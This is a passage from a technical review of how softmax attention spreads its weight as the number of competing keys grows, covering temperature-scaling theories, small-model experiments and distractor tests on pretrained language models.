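Softmax gives comparable weights to keys whose scores differ by no more than about one temperature. Near the query, a key's cosine falls short of 1 by about half its squared distance, so the keys that compete with a near-perfect match lie within a distance of order √temperature. The expected number of keys in that patch of the surface is proportional to

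n × temperature^((d − 1)/2)

The number of keys in the patch stays constant only if the inverse temperature grows as n^(2/(d − 1)). If the inverse temperature grows more slowly, the patch contains ever more keys and every weight tends to zero, whereas faster growth leaves all the attention on the nearest key. At exactly this rate, a few of the nearest keys share most of the attention, in proportions that vary randomly from one context to another.

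The power of n has a tiny exponent in high dimensions, so the required sharpness grows slowly. With d = 64, a common size for a head's keys, the exponent is 2/63, or about 0.032. Going from a thousand keys to a million raises the required sharpness by only about 25 per cent, whereas log n doubles and √(log n) rises by 41 per cent. The power law starts to grow faster than log n only at about 5 × 10¹³ keys.

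The 25 per cent figure describes the limit of very long contexts, where the best keys lie close to the query. In 64 dimensions, even a million keys are too few to reach that limit. The best of a thousand random keys typically has a cosine of about 0.38 with the query, and the best of a million about 0.55. As the number of keys grows from a thousand to a million, the average gap between the top two scores shrinks by roughly 40 per cent, so the sharpness needed to separate them rises by roughly 70 per cent.

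The relevant dimension may also be lower than that of the key vectors. Bruno and colleagues show that if the keys occupy a lower-dimensional surface passing through the query, the dimension of that surface replaces d − 1. On a ten-dimensional surface, going from a thousand keys to a million requires about four times the sharpness. Applying the law to a trained head therefore requires knowing how its keys are arranged near the query.

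### A single count behind the different laws

Bruno and colleagues conclude that the three laws describe different geometries of competing scores and do not contradict one another. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, provide a formula that covers them all. For a given query, let C(t) be the number of keys whose scores lie within t of the highest score, including the highest-scoring key itself. Then

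critical inverse temperature = the largest value of log C(t) / t, over all gaps t above zero

They prove that if the inverse temperature grows more slowly than this quantity, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero. If it grows faster, the top key receives all the attention. The proof makes no assumption about randomness or independence.

With equally similar competitors, C(t) jumps from 1 to n at a gap of 1 − ρ, so the formula gives log n / (1 − ρ), the boundary Chen and colleagues found. If 4,095 keys score 6 below the top one, the critical value is log 4,096 / 6, or 1.39. A single competitor 0.5 below the top key gives the same value, since log 2 / 0.5 is also 1.39. One strong distractor can therefore require as much sharpness as thousands of weak ones. If two keys tie for the top score, the critical value is infinite, because no temperature can separate them.

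Hayase and Karakida estimated this quantity in two trained models and fitted its growth as a power of log n, but no single power fits both models. For Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, run on books and scientific papers at two and four times its training length of 8,192 tokens, the fitted powers were between 1.7 and 2.3. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters that they trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, the powers were between 0.5 and 0.7. These estimates were fairly close to the powers that worked best for Qwen's text prediction and to those the small model learned when its temperature was trainable.

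In both models, the number of competitors that determined the critical value hardly rose, or even fell, as the context grew, but their gap to the top key narrowed, much faster in Qwen. This looks more like competition from a few strong distractors than from a growing number of weak ones.

The fitted powers are a weak guide to much longer texts, since log n rises only from 4.2 to 6.9 across the small model's range of 64 to 1,024 tokens. The analysis measures gaps from the highest-scoring key, which may be an attention sink rather than the target. The estimates exclude the 3 to 9 per cent of score rows in which keys tied exactly for the highest score.

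### The effective number of distractors

Most tokens in a long text may have almost no chance of competing with the target, so *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* interprets N as an effective number of distractors, counting only those with a real chance of scoring near the target. Filtering 10,000 effective distractors down to 100 lowers the lead required by the extreme-value bound from 4.3σ to 3.0σ. The filter may also discard the target, so the paper adds the probability of that to the bound.

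The definition has no exact cut-off, and different ways of counting can give very different answers. Take the earlier example of 4,096 keys at a temperature of 1, with one distractor 0.5 behind the target and the rest 6 behind:

- Counting only the distractors within 1 point of the target gives 1.
- The distractor sum is 10.8. This is the number of distractors exactly tied with the target that would take the same amount of attention.
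- Another measure, which Park uses, is the reciprocal of the sum of the distractors' squared shares of attention. It equals K when K distractors share the attention equally, and here it gives 294.

The reciprocal measure helps show whether the lost attention went to a few keys or to many, and the cut-off count helps identify possible rivals. Every measure except the cut-off count changes with temperature. Park proves that, for some kinds of clustered context, no single effective length gives the right distractor total at every temperature. An effective number estimated for one head at one temperature therefore may not apply to another head or temperature.

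### Correlated tokens and near-copies

Text violates the assumptions of all three models. Competitors vary in how similar they are to the target, and in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that similar passages scored 4 to 8 points above dissimilar ones. Scores are also not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a context and documents repeat names, phrases and whole passages.

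*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* tests its assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt had one sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences. The experimenters added up the attention each filler sentence received at every head, then took logarithms and standardised them to get scores. In both models, the scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution. With 100 filler sentences, scores at nearby positions were also clearly correlated.

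The largest standardised scores in Llama were 93 to 97 per cent of √(2 log N). This match is partly a coincidence, because √(2 log N) is well above the average maximum of normal scores when there are so few distractors. That average is 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 for 20, 50 and 100 draws, and Llama's values were about a fifth higher, at 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0. In Gemma, the value for 50 sentences was 4.2, far above the predicted 2.8. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but a lead set by it could be too small for a particular head. The test also used whole sentences, and the scores of individual keys may behave differently.

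Correlation between distractors can lower or raise the lead the target needs, depending on what is held fixed. Park separates two effects in a model where distractors come in groups with correlated scores. If the number of distractors and the variance of their scores stay the same, stronger correlation within groups lowers the expected logarithm of the distractor sum, because there are fewer independent chances of an extreme value. But adding copies of distractors always increases the sum. If every distractor appears eight times, the sum is eight times as large, and the target needs an extra lead of log 8, about 2.1, at a temperature of 1.

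Near-copies of a competing key can take more weight from the target than exact copies, because each one has another chance of matching the query unusually well. Park illustrates this with a sentence encoder, using banking questions from 77 categories and applying softmax to the similarities between sentences. With one key per category, the relevant key received an average weight of 0.38. The weight fell to 0.29 when half of the irrelevant categories contributed eight exact copies each, and to 0.23 when they contributed eight different questions each. These losses remained after the temperature was tuned on separate questions, which adjusted somewhat for the longer list. The same reasoning applies to any softmax over similarity scores, although the experiment did not test a language model's attention heads.

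Dividing each distractor's term by the size of its group would cancel the effect of exact copies, but a group of near-copies could still contain one exceptionally high score. Park proves that, with M large groups, the target still needs a lead of about σ√(2 log M) after this correction, even with the best temperature. Averaging the scores within each group first multiplies that lead by √r, where r is the correlation within groups. For 10,000 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the lead falls from 4.3σ to 3.0σ. This works only if someone has already sorted the keys into groups and the target's group contains no distractors. When Park put three distractors in the target's group, averaging cut the relevant weight to 0.005.

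Bruno and colleagues prove that the law for random keys on a sphere keeps the same exponent, even with rotary position embedding, if tokens are correlated only within a fixed distance of each other and close matches to the query do not occur in clumps. Repeated passages violate both conditions, because a copy may appear thousands of tokens later and match the query just as well. When close matches do clump, the same growth rate often still applies, but attention is divided differently among the top keys.

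## Small models trained on short inputs and tested on long ones

Each theory of the required lead assumes a particular distribution of distractor scores. Researchers do not need that assumption with a small model trained on an artificial task, because they generate every input, know which key is the target and can read off every score. They train the model on short inputs and then test it on much longer ones without changing its parameters.

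### Finding the largest item in a set

Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. A small feedforward network processes each item before the head compares them, and another turns the head's output into an answer. They trained the model for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items.

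The setup is deliberately simple. Information about the items can reach the answer only through this one head, so its weights show directly which items the model relies on. Picking the largest item also suits softmax, which smoothly approximates picking the highest score.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs. The last column is the average gap between the two highest priorities, which for n uniformly distributed priorities is 1/(n + 1).

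| Items in the set | Accuracy | Average gap between the top two priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.0039 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.00098 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.00024 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

At 16,384 items the model does little better than guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls gradually as the inputs get longer.

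Veličković and colleagues also plotted the head's weights on the 16 highest-priority items in each of 32 random sets, doubling the set size from one plot to the next. At the training size, nearly all the attention goes to the top item. As the sets grow, it spreads to the items just below, and eventually the weights become nearly equal.

Larger sets contain more items just below the top, which makes this task harder in a way that the earlier example with a fixed lead of 6 does not capture. Suppose scores rise linearly with priority, and the scores at priorities 0 and 1 differ by S. The distractor sum for n items then averages about n/S. With S = 50, that is about 0.3 for 16 items and 82 for 4,096. To keep the target's weight steady, S would have to grow in proportion to n, which is far faster than log n. The model of random keys on a sphere gives the same growth rate for a sphere in three-dimensional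 space. Trained scores need not rise linearly, and a steeper rise near the top would postpone the failure.

### Spread-out attention or the wrong winner

A head can miss the largest item because it spreads its attention too widely or because it gives another item the highest score. Setting a trained network's temperature to zero distinguishes these causes, because all the attention then goes to the highest-scoring key. Any remaining errors must come from the scores or from the layers that process the head's output.

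*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies this test to several small networks. It distinguishes dispersion from both poor resolution and carried error. Poor resolution means that a network's scores are too inexact to separate close competitors, while carried error builds up when a network runs the same layer many times.

A task based on the card game SET isolates dispersion. Three cards form a set if every attribute, such as colour or shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The network receives one card and a table of others, and must judge whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. This requires a layer that, unlike an ordinary head, scores pairs of cards, but softmax divides the weight among pairs just as it does among keys. The number of competing pairs grows from 28 with 8 cards on the table to 1,128 with 48.

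Mohsenvand first set the layer's parameters by hand so that a pair completing a set always scores 1.5 higher than the nearest miss, which makes ranking errors impossible. For P pairs, the temperature is 1.5 / log(2P). This gives each near miss 1/(2P) of a true set's weight, so even P near misses together have only half the weight of one true set. The temperature for 8 cards is 0.37, and a layer fixed at that value starts to misread some deals at 48 cards. A layer tuned for 32 cards makes no errors until 256 cards. When the temperature fell as the number of pairs grew, the layer read every deal correctly up to 364 cards, the largest size tested.

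The worst-case rule explains why the layer tuned for 8 cards does not fail immediately. The cards in this version have six attributes, and a random pair misses on exactly one of them about 1.6 per cent of the time, so a table of 48 cards has about 19 such near misses. At the temperature for 8 cards, each near miss has 1/56 of the weight of a true set. Together they have about a third of a true set's weight on average, and more in unlucky deals.

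Trained networks failed in the same way. Mohsenvand tested six that had learned the four-attribute game on tables of 8 cards. With 364 cards, they were right on 72.0 per cent of deals on average, and three of the six did no better than chance. The same parameters gave 99.8 per cent at zero temperature. Multiplying the attention scores by 2, 4 and 8, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by those numbers, gave 83.1, 98.7 and 99.7 per cent. The networks had learned to rank the pairs almost perfectly, and nearly all errors came from spread-out attention.

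The maximum-finding head also makes scoring errors. Mohsenvand trained 20 copies of it, and their accuracy on sets of 4,096 items averaged 17.6 per cent. Setting the temperature to zero, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring item, raised this only to 36.3 per cent, so the highest-scoring item was the wrong one in nearly two-thirds of sets.

The cause was a small bias in the scores. Within each class, the score rose with priority, but the networks also gave each class its own constant offset, equal to between 0.19% and 0.60% of the priority range. An item from a class with a larger offset could therefore outscore one with a slightly higher priority. A simulation that added these offsets to the priorities and picked the item with the highest total came within half a percentage point of the networks' zero-temperature accuracy at 4,096 items.

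In about 5% of sets of 16, a rival lies within 0.003 of the top item, so Mohsenvand slightly overstates the case in saying that a network never has to rank items this close together in sets of that size. A set of 4,096 has about 12 rivals that close on average. A bias that has almost no effect in training therefore determines most of the answers in large sets.

These copies are somewhat weaker than the original head. Their accuracy was up to 18.5 percentage points below the published curve under one interpretation of the original training penalty, and up to 11.4 points below it under another. This leaves uncertain how much of the original's failure comes from ranking errors, but some of it does. Veličković and colleagues describe sets in which the largest item did not get the highest score, and adjusting the temperature to the head's entropy raised accuracy by at most four points.

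Removing the weakest competitors also helps only partly. In another version of the task, Vasylenko and colleagues used a form of entmax that learns how to rescale scores with length, and accuracy stayed above 60 per cent at 4,096 items. Entmax cannot correct the order of two close scores.

### When the comparisons are right but the total is wrong

Another of Mohsenvand's networks finds the maximum by learning to count how many rivals outrank each item. It receives a yes-or-no signal for each pair of items, indicating which has the higher priority. The maximum should have a count of zero. During training the count was soft, with each rival adding a fraction between 0 and 1, and a softmax over the counts produced the answer.

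This network was right on 42 per cent of sets with 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the fractions with exact zeros and ones and picked the lowest count, without changing the parameters, accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent at every size up to 16,384 in all ten training runs. The network had learned the right comparisons, and its errors came from calculating with fractions instead of exact zeros and ones.

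The amount each rival added to the count varied slightly with class, by 0.0012 to 0.0027 on average. This variation is negligible over 15 rivals, but over 4,095 it adds up to the equivalent of 5 to 11 rivals. The correct answer depends on telling a count of 0 from a count of 1, and the accumulated error outweighs this difference, much as many weak distractors together outweigh a target.

The counting network is not entirely comparable to the ordinary softmax head, because it receives exact comparisons and does not have to learn a score for priority. Its near-perfect result at zero temperature shows that soft reading can hide a correct rule, but does not suggest that most heads that fail on long inputs have such a rule.

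Carried error arises only in networks that run one layer repeatedly and pass numbers from each run to the next. Mohsenvand trained such a network to carry out depth-first search, which explores a graph by following each path as far as it goes before turning back. At the depths used in training, the correct answer led the best wrong answer by about 15. Deeper in the search, the lead fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network gave a wrong answer whenever the lead was negative. In a version that passed on only yes-or-no bits, the lead was 10.0 near the start and 9.1 at a depth of 63. An ordinary transformer has no such loop within a single pass, so carried error is less relevant to one head.

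Sharper attention can also make a network worse. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) studies small networks that judge whether the current letter matches the one N positions back, a task they did worse on as N grew. Sigmoid attention and attention restricted to the highest scores both reduced this decline, which is consistent with dispersion. However, softmax with scores scaled by length did not reduce it, and two predictions of the dispersion account failed. Lowering the temperature to 0.67 reduced d′, which measures how well the networks separate matches from non-matches, from 2.70 to 2.20 at N = 1. The networks were using the attention on other positions to compute their answer, so concentrating it on one position removed information they needed.

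### Where attention peaks and how high the peak is

Some heads select a key by its position rather than its content. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single head to copy the token K positions before the last one. The tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 20. Training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and test sequences had up to 48.

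Accuracy on longer inputs depended mainly on how the model encoded position. With K = 1, a head using rotary position embedding had an accuracy of 1.00 at 12 tokens and 0.83 at 48. A head with learned absolute positions, where each position has its own trained vector, had perfect accuracy at the training lengths but scored about 0.07 beyond them, compared with 0.05 for chance.

The absolute scheme fails because training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the sixteenth. On a longer sequence, the head keeps attending to some fixed position inside the old range, regardless of where the target is. It fails to find the right key even at the first lengths tested beyond the training range, when there are only a few more competing keys.

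With rotary embedding, the positional part of a score depends only on how far apart the query and the key are. A preference for the key two places back is therefore the same in a sequence of 16 tokens as in one of 48. In every training run and at every length, the rotary head's average attention peaked at the correct distance, but the peak was lower in longer sequences.

Singh and colleagues fitted the target's weight at length L with

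target's weight ≈ 1 / (α + c(L − 1))

If α is 1, this is the distractor-sum formula, with c equal to the average of exp(−margin) over the other keys. The table gives the fitted values, the uniform margin over the other keys that would produce the same c, and the length at which the formula gives the target a weight of one half.

| Distance K | α | c | R² | Equivalent lead | Length at half weight |
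|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.0220 | 0.914 | 3.8 | 55 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.0067 | 0.926 | 5.0 | 141 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0096 | 0.943 | 4.6 | 105 |

R² is the share of the variation in the inverse weight that the fit explains. Values above 0.9 are fairly good, but each fit covers only seven lengths between 12 and 48, so the last column is an extrapolation. An α of 0.82 would give a weight above 1 at very short lengths, so the formula is only approximate for K = 1.

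The measured weights suggest one possible reason for the imperfect fit. In a run with K = 2, the peak barely changed at shorter lengths (0.83 at both 12 and 16 tokens and 0.82 at 24), then fell to 0.76 at 32 and 0.69 at 48. The head may have learned to suppress keys at distances that occurred in training better than keys at other distances. If so, a line fitted across the whole range would understate the decline at greater lengths.

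The average over competitors matters more than the closest one. For K = 2, the smallest margin was 2.30. If all 47 other keys in a sequence of 48 were that close, the target's weight would be 0.18, far below the measured 0.69.

Accuracy can also stay high when the correct token loses attention weight. The head with K = 2 still answered perfectly at 48 tokens because the remaining 31 per cent of its attention was spread over many tokens, and no single wrong answer received enough to outweigh the correct one.

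Other position schemes show even more clearly the difference between where attention peaks and how high the peak is. ALiBi, which penalises distance, solved the task for K = 1 but scored only 0.11 to 0.13 for K = 2, because its attention peaked at the adjacent token. With a learned bias for each distance, attention peaked at the right token, but accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 as the sequence grew. All distant positions share one bias in this scheme, so the head cannot suppress them individually.

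Singh and colleagues also tried removing softmax. This avoids dilution, but accuracy fell from 0.96 at training lengths to 0.07 at 48 tokens. Training had constrained the scores only at the distances it covered, so nothing kept them low at greater distances.

### How the task and the training change the failure length

The length at which softmax fails varies. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small transformers of two to six layers on sequences of 64 tokens and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. On associative recall, where the model looks up the values paired with given keys, softmax scored 97.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens, 80.2 per cent at 16,384 and 3.0 per cent at 65,536. On copying, it scored 85.5 per cent at 4,096 tokens, which implies a low error rate per token, about one in 26,000 if errors were independent.

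Softmax models failed at much shorter lengths on sorting and reversing sequences, scoring zero on both at 128 tokens, twice the training length. Weak competitors probably contributed, because models that attended only to the 32 highest-scoring keys got 92.5 per cent on sorting and 98.7 per cent on reversing at that length. Doubling the number of keys would normally do little harm to a head with a large lead, but these tasks require a precise selection at every step, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

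Training on longer inputs also reduced c. For K = 2, Singh and colleagues found that c was 0.0135 after training on lengths of 4 to 12, 0.0070 for 8 to 16 and 0.0021 for 8 to 32. Widening the model from 32 to 128 entries per vector reduced c from 0.0171 to 0.0004. These are single runs, but both trends suggest that a larger model trained on longer texts would disperse more slowly. Dividing the same width among four heads increased dispersion, lowering the average peak at 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30.

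The distinction between location and height also held in a slightly more realistic model. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, four heads and feedforward layers to shift a whole sequence by three places. With rotary embedding, accuracy stayed at 1.00 up to 48 tokens, and the relevant head spread its attention over distances in the same way at 16 tokens as at 48. With learned absolute positions, accuracy fell to 0.37, close to the share of positions seen in training, which was one-third.

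### From one known head to large pretrained models

In these small models, an experimenter can hold the parameters fixed and change only the temperature, the number of competing keys or the way the network reads its scores. The experimenter can then trace an error to a particular cause more confidently than in a language model, where many heads may contribute to one answer and nobody has specified what each should do.

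The same control limits how far the results apply. A large language model trains on texts of many lengths, so its heads are exposed to many competing keys during training and may learn wider margins or ways to divide the task between them. Finding a maximum also gets harder as the input grows because the rivals get closer, which doesn't happen in most text. A name that appears once in a document can keep the same lead however many unrelated words surround it, but a document full of similar names may be closer to the artificial task.

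Large models can also divide a problem into steps. Mohsenvand gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and shortest paths, with eight inputs per task at each size. It answered all 64 questions correctly when the inputs had 16 items, and 63 of the 64 when they had 64 items. On the larger graph problems it wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens per answer. The small models had to answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. A model that works through a problem in writing can succeed even if no single head could make the whole selection at once, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how any one head behaves.

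Veličković and colleagues prompted one pretrained model, Gemma 2B, to find the maximum of a sequence and found that attention in its first layer became more dispersed as the sequence grew. They measured dispersion by entropy, which can rise even when the target key's score stays just as far above every competitor's. They did not test whether the model's answer depended on any of those heads.

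## Attention measured in pretrained models as strong distractors are added

The rise in entropy that Veličković and colleagues found in Gemma 2B's first layer is a poor guide to competition between keys, because entropy can rise with the number of keys even when no score changes. In the earlier example with a lead of 6, it goes from 0.25 with 16 keys to 7.9 with 4,096, close to the maximum of 8.3. First-layer heads are also unlikely to have the largest number as their target, since their keys contain little beyond each token's identity and position. The measurements therefore don't show how much attention strong distractors take from a target. Measuring that requires prompts in which the experimenters know which passage contains the answer and control how many others resemble it.

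### Raising the share of related passages

Gao and colleagues built such prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each prompt had a question, one passage with the answer and enough other passages to fill a fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The questions came from the public datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA.

Some of the other passages were related to the question but did not contain the answer. Gao and colleagues found these with a keyword search of Wikipedia and used GPT-4o-mini to discard any that gave the answer in other words. The rest were either easy filler (a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky) or random Wikipedia passages. Each passage had roughly 100 to 150 tokens, and their order was shuffled. Gao and colleagues then raised the share of related passages from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the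 length fixed, with 200 questions per setting. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. In a manual check of 400 grades, they found 17 correct answers marked as wrong.

The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with easy filler making up the rest of the text.

| Model | No related passages | 1% | 10% | 100% | Share of the total loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
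| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

If accuracy fell linearly, the share in the last column would be 0.1 in every row. Gao and colleagues report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in their text, but their accuracy figures give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the other three datasets, with the same filler and length, the share ranges from 0.22 for Qwen3-Next-80B on PopQA to just above 1 for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. In that last case, accuracy was slightly lower at 10 per cent than at 100.

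These shares are rough because, with 200 questions, an accuracy near 70 per cent is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and Qwen3-Next-80B lost only 14 points in all. Ten per cent of such a long text is about 100 passages, so the result doesn't mean that a handful of related passages always causes most of the loss. The first ten or so passages lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 20.5 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 1.5.

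### Margins in the retrieval heads

To explain the early drop, Gao and colleagues measured scores inside Llama-3.1-8B. Most heads do not look up information for the answer, so they found those that do by adapting a method from *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Earlier searches for retrieval heads looked for literal copying. The newer method, which *DySCO* (2026) gives as a formula, adds up a head's attention weights from every question token to every token of the relevant passage, then keeps the 1 to 2 per cent of heads with the highest totals.

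At 128,000 tokens, many attention weights were too small for the computer to represent, so Gao and colleagues ranked heads by their average score before softmax. They chose the heads on 50 questions and measured margins on the other 150. The ranking of all heads was almost the same on both sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Ranking heads by raw scores can mislead, because adding a constant to all of a head's scores leaves its weights unchanged. A head that scores every token highly could rank near the top without attending more to the relevant passage than to other text. The measured margins suggest that the chosen heads did attend more to it. From the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer, the relevant passage's average score was 7 to 10 above the easy filler's and 2 to 3 above that of related passages. Related passages scored 5.83 above filler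 on average. Since exp(5.83) is about 340, one related token adds about as much to the softmax denominator as 340 filler tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B the average gap was 6.52.

The gap shrank from 8.0 to 4.1 as the share of related passages rose from 1 to 90 per cent, which reduces the ratio from about 3,000 to about 60. Gao and colleagues see this as a further reason for the early drop, since the first related passages have the largest advantage over the filler they replace. The gap may have shrunk because the surrounding text altered the scores, or because a text with a thousand keyword matches includes weaker matches than a text with ten.

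### A formula for the mixture

Gao and colleagues' formula applies the distractor sum to whole passages. Suppose the target passage has T_g tokens, each with score s, and the distractors have T_d tokens in total, of which a fraction p is related. Filler tokens trail the target by a margin Δe and related tokens by a smaller margin Δh. At a temperature of 1:

1. The target passage adds T_g × exp(s) to the softmax denominator.
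2. The filler adds (1 − p) × T_d × exp(s − Δe).
3. The related passages add p × T_d × exp(s − Δh).
4. Dividing everything by the target passage's contribution gives

target passage's weight = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

where a = (T_d / T_g) × exp(−Δe) and b = (T_d / T_g) × exp(−Δh). The question, the instructions and any attention sink would add another constant to the denominator.

In the published version, a and b contain T_d instead of T_d / T_g. Gao and colleagues divide by exp(s) but drop the target passage's length, T_g, because it is small compared with the distractors' length. T_g should stay, because the tokens in a 125-token target passage together have 125 times the weight of a single token with the same score.

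With 125-token passages in a text of 128,000 tokens, T_d / T_g is about 1,024. Margins of 8.5 and 2.5, taken from the measured ranges, give a = 0.21 and b = 84. The table lists the resulting weights alongside Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Related share | Related passages | Target passage's weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.49 | 85.5% |
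| 5% | 51 | 0.19 | 76.0% |
| 10% | 102 | 0.10 | 72.5% |
| 40% | 410 | 0.03 | 66.0% |
| 100% | 1,024 | 0.01 | 62.0% |

Without the correction, the weights at 0, 10 and 100 per cent would be 0.037, 0.0009 and 0.0001. The error makes the curve far too low and somewhat exaggerates its early drop, but it still falls steeply and then flattens.

This shape is called convex. It arises because the weight is 1/D, where the denominator D grows linearly with p. The weight's first derivative is −(b − a)/D² and its second is 2(b − a)²/D³. Related tokens outscore filler, so b is larger than a, which makes the first derivative negative and the second positive. The weight therefore always falls as p rises, but ever more slowly. In the example, each percentage point of related text adds 0.84 to D. The first point raises D from 1.2 to 2.0 and cuts the weight by 41 per cent, while the last raises it from 84.2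 to 85.1 and cuts the weight by 1 per cent.

The number of related passages matters more here than their share. Each one adds 0.08 to the denominator, and about ten bring the target's weight below one half. In a text of 4,000 tokens, 10 per cent is only about three passages, and the formula gives the target weights of 0.99, 0.79 and 0.28 when 0, 10 and 100 per cent of the passages are related. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at that length showed no early drop and was 89.0, 89.5 and 82.5 per cent at the same shares.

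Accuracy is only loosely related to the calculated attention weight. At 128,000 tokens, the first 1 per cent of related passages accounts for 42 per cent of the calculated fall in weight but only 6 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's loss of accuracy. When every distractor was related, the model still answered 62 per cent of questions correctly, although the formula gives the target passage about 1 per cent of the attention. The model may have learned some answers in training, rely on heads with larger margins or need only a weak signal of the answer.

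The formula may also underestimate the target's weight, because it calculates a passage's mass from its average score, which gives too low a figure. If 124 tokens in a passage score 0 and one scores 8, the average score of 0.064 implies a mass of 133, but the actual mass is about 3,105, or 23 times as much. If only the target passage had such a peak, its weight would be 0.73 with 10 per cent related passages and 0.22 with 100 per cent. If the other passages had similar peaks, the effects would cancel. If a sink took four-fifths of a head's attention in a text of pure filler, the first 10 per cent of related passages would account for 62 per cent of the fall in the target's weight instead of 89 per cent. The measured margins are therefore good evidence that related passages added early reduce the target's weight more than those added later, but not of how much attention the target had at any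 point.

### Which distractors confuse a model

Ghaffari and colleagues, in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, tested competition through prompts alone. They hid a fact and several similarly phrased decoys with different values among sentences from a novel, then asked GPT-4o for the fact. It was right in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight out of ten with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. All six wrong answers were decoys from the prompt, not invented values. The evidence that length mattered is weak, because if six errors fell at random among the 40 trials, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that none fell in the ten with the shortest prompts.

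Another experiment varied only the kind of distractor, keeping the prompt at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. One record answered a question about a fictional character, such as what Stannis Baratheon's castle is called.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
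| Same sentence template, different character | 88.9% | 96.7% | about 85% |
| Same template, character with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% | about 89% |

Only Claude's drop, of 11.1 points, was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it came from four errors in 36 usable answers. About a third of the calls to Claude and 96 per cent of those to Gemma failed. The models may also have already known some of the answers, since the characters came from popular fiction.

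Even so, the results suggest that a distractor's wording is an unreliable guide to its strength. Shared surnames made the names look much more alike, but accuracy was, if anything, higher than with unrelated names in the same template. A first name may be enough for a model to tell two relatives apart. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record in every answer, including the wrong ones, which suggests that it found the record but made a mistake when extracting the answer.

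In the secret-code test on Gemma-3-4B, decoys replaced some of the 50 filler sentences. Accuracy was 100 per cent with no decoys, 67 per cent with one, 33 per cent with two and 7 per cent with five, in 15 trials each. This resembles the early drop that Gao and colleagues found, but the decoys repeated the true sentence word for word with a different number, so the prompt gave the model no apparent way to tell which code was right. Guessing would give 50, 33 and 17 per cent with one, two and five decoys, which is close to the results given so few trials. When a label such as "backup code" distinguished the decoys, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent even with 100 of them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a target has no lead over its rivals, but not how a target loses its lead.

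### Old values of the same variable

Records that change over time are a source of strong distractors, because every old value appears beside the same name as the current one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a log of 46 variables, such as "visual art" or "landform", with between 3 and 400 values each in mixed order, and asked for the latest value of every variable. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per variable. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As updates increased, models returned much older values and eventually many that had never appeared in the log.

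A log with more updates is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied how many of the 46 variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked for two variables, but less than 5 per cent of the time when asked for all 46, so length alone can't explain the errors. However, the number of old values competing for each answer was the same in every condition, and only the number of answers the model had to give changed.

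Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each variable in the same kind of log. As the number of values rose from 3 to 300, accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 to 3 per cent. Accuracy on the first value was still 96 per cent with 50 values and fell to 25 per cent with 300. Both questions used the same text and number of competing values, so neither can account for the difference. Of the errors on the latest value, 56 per cent were earlier values of the same variable and 43 per cent were failures to give any value. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early positions, but they did not measure attention.

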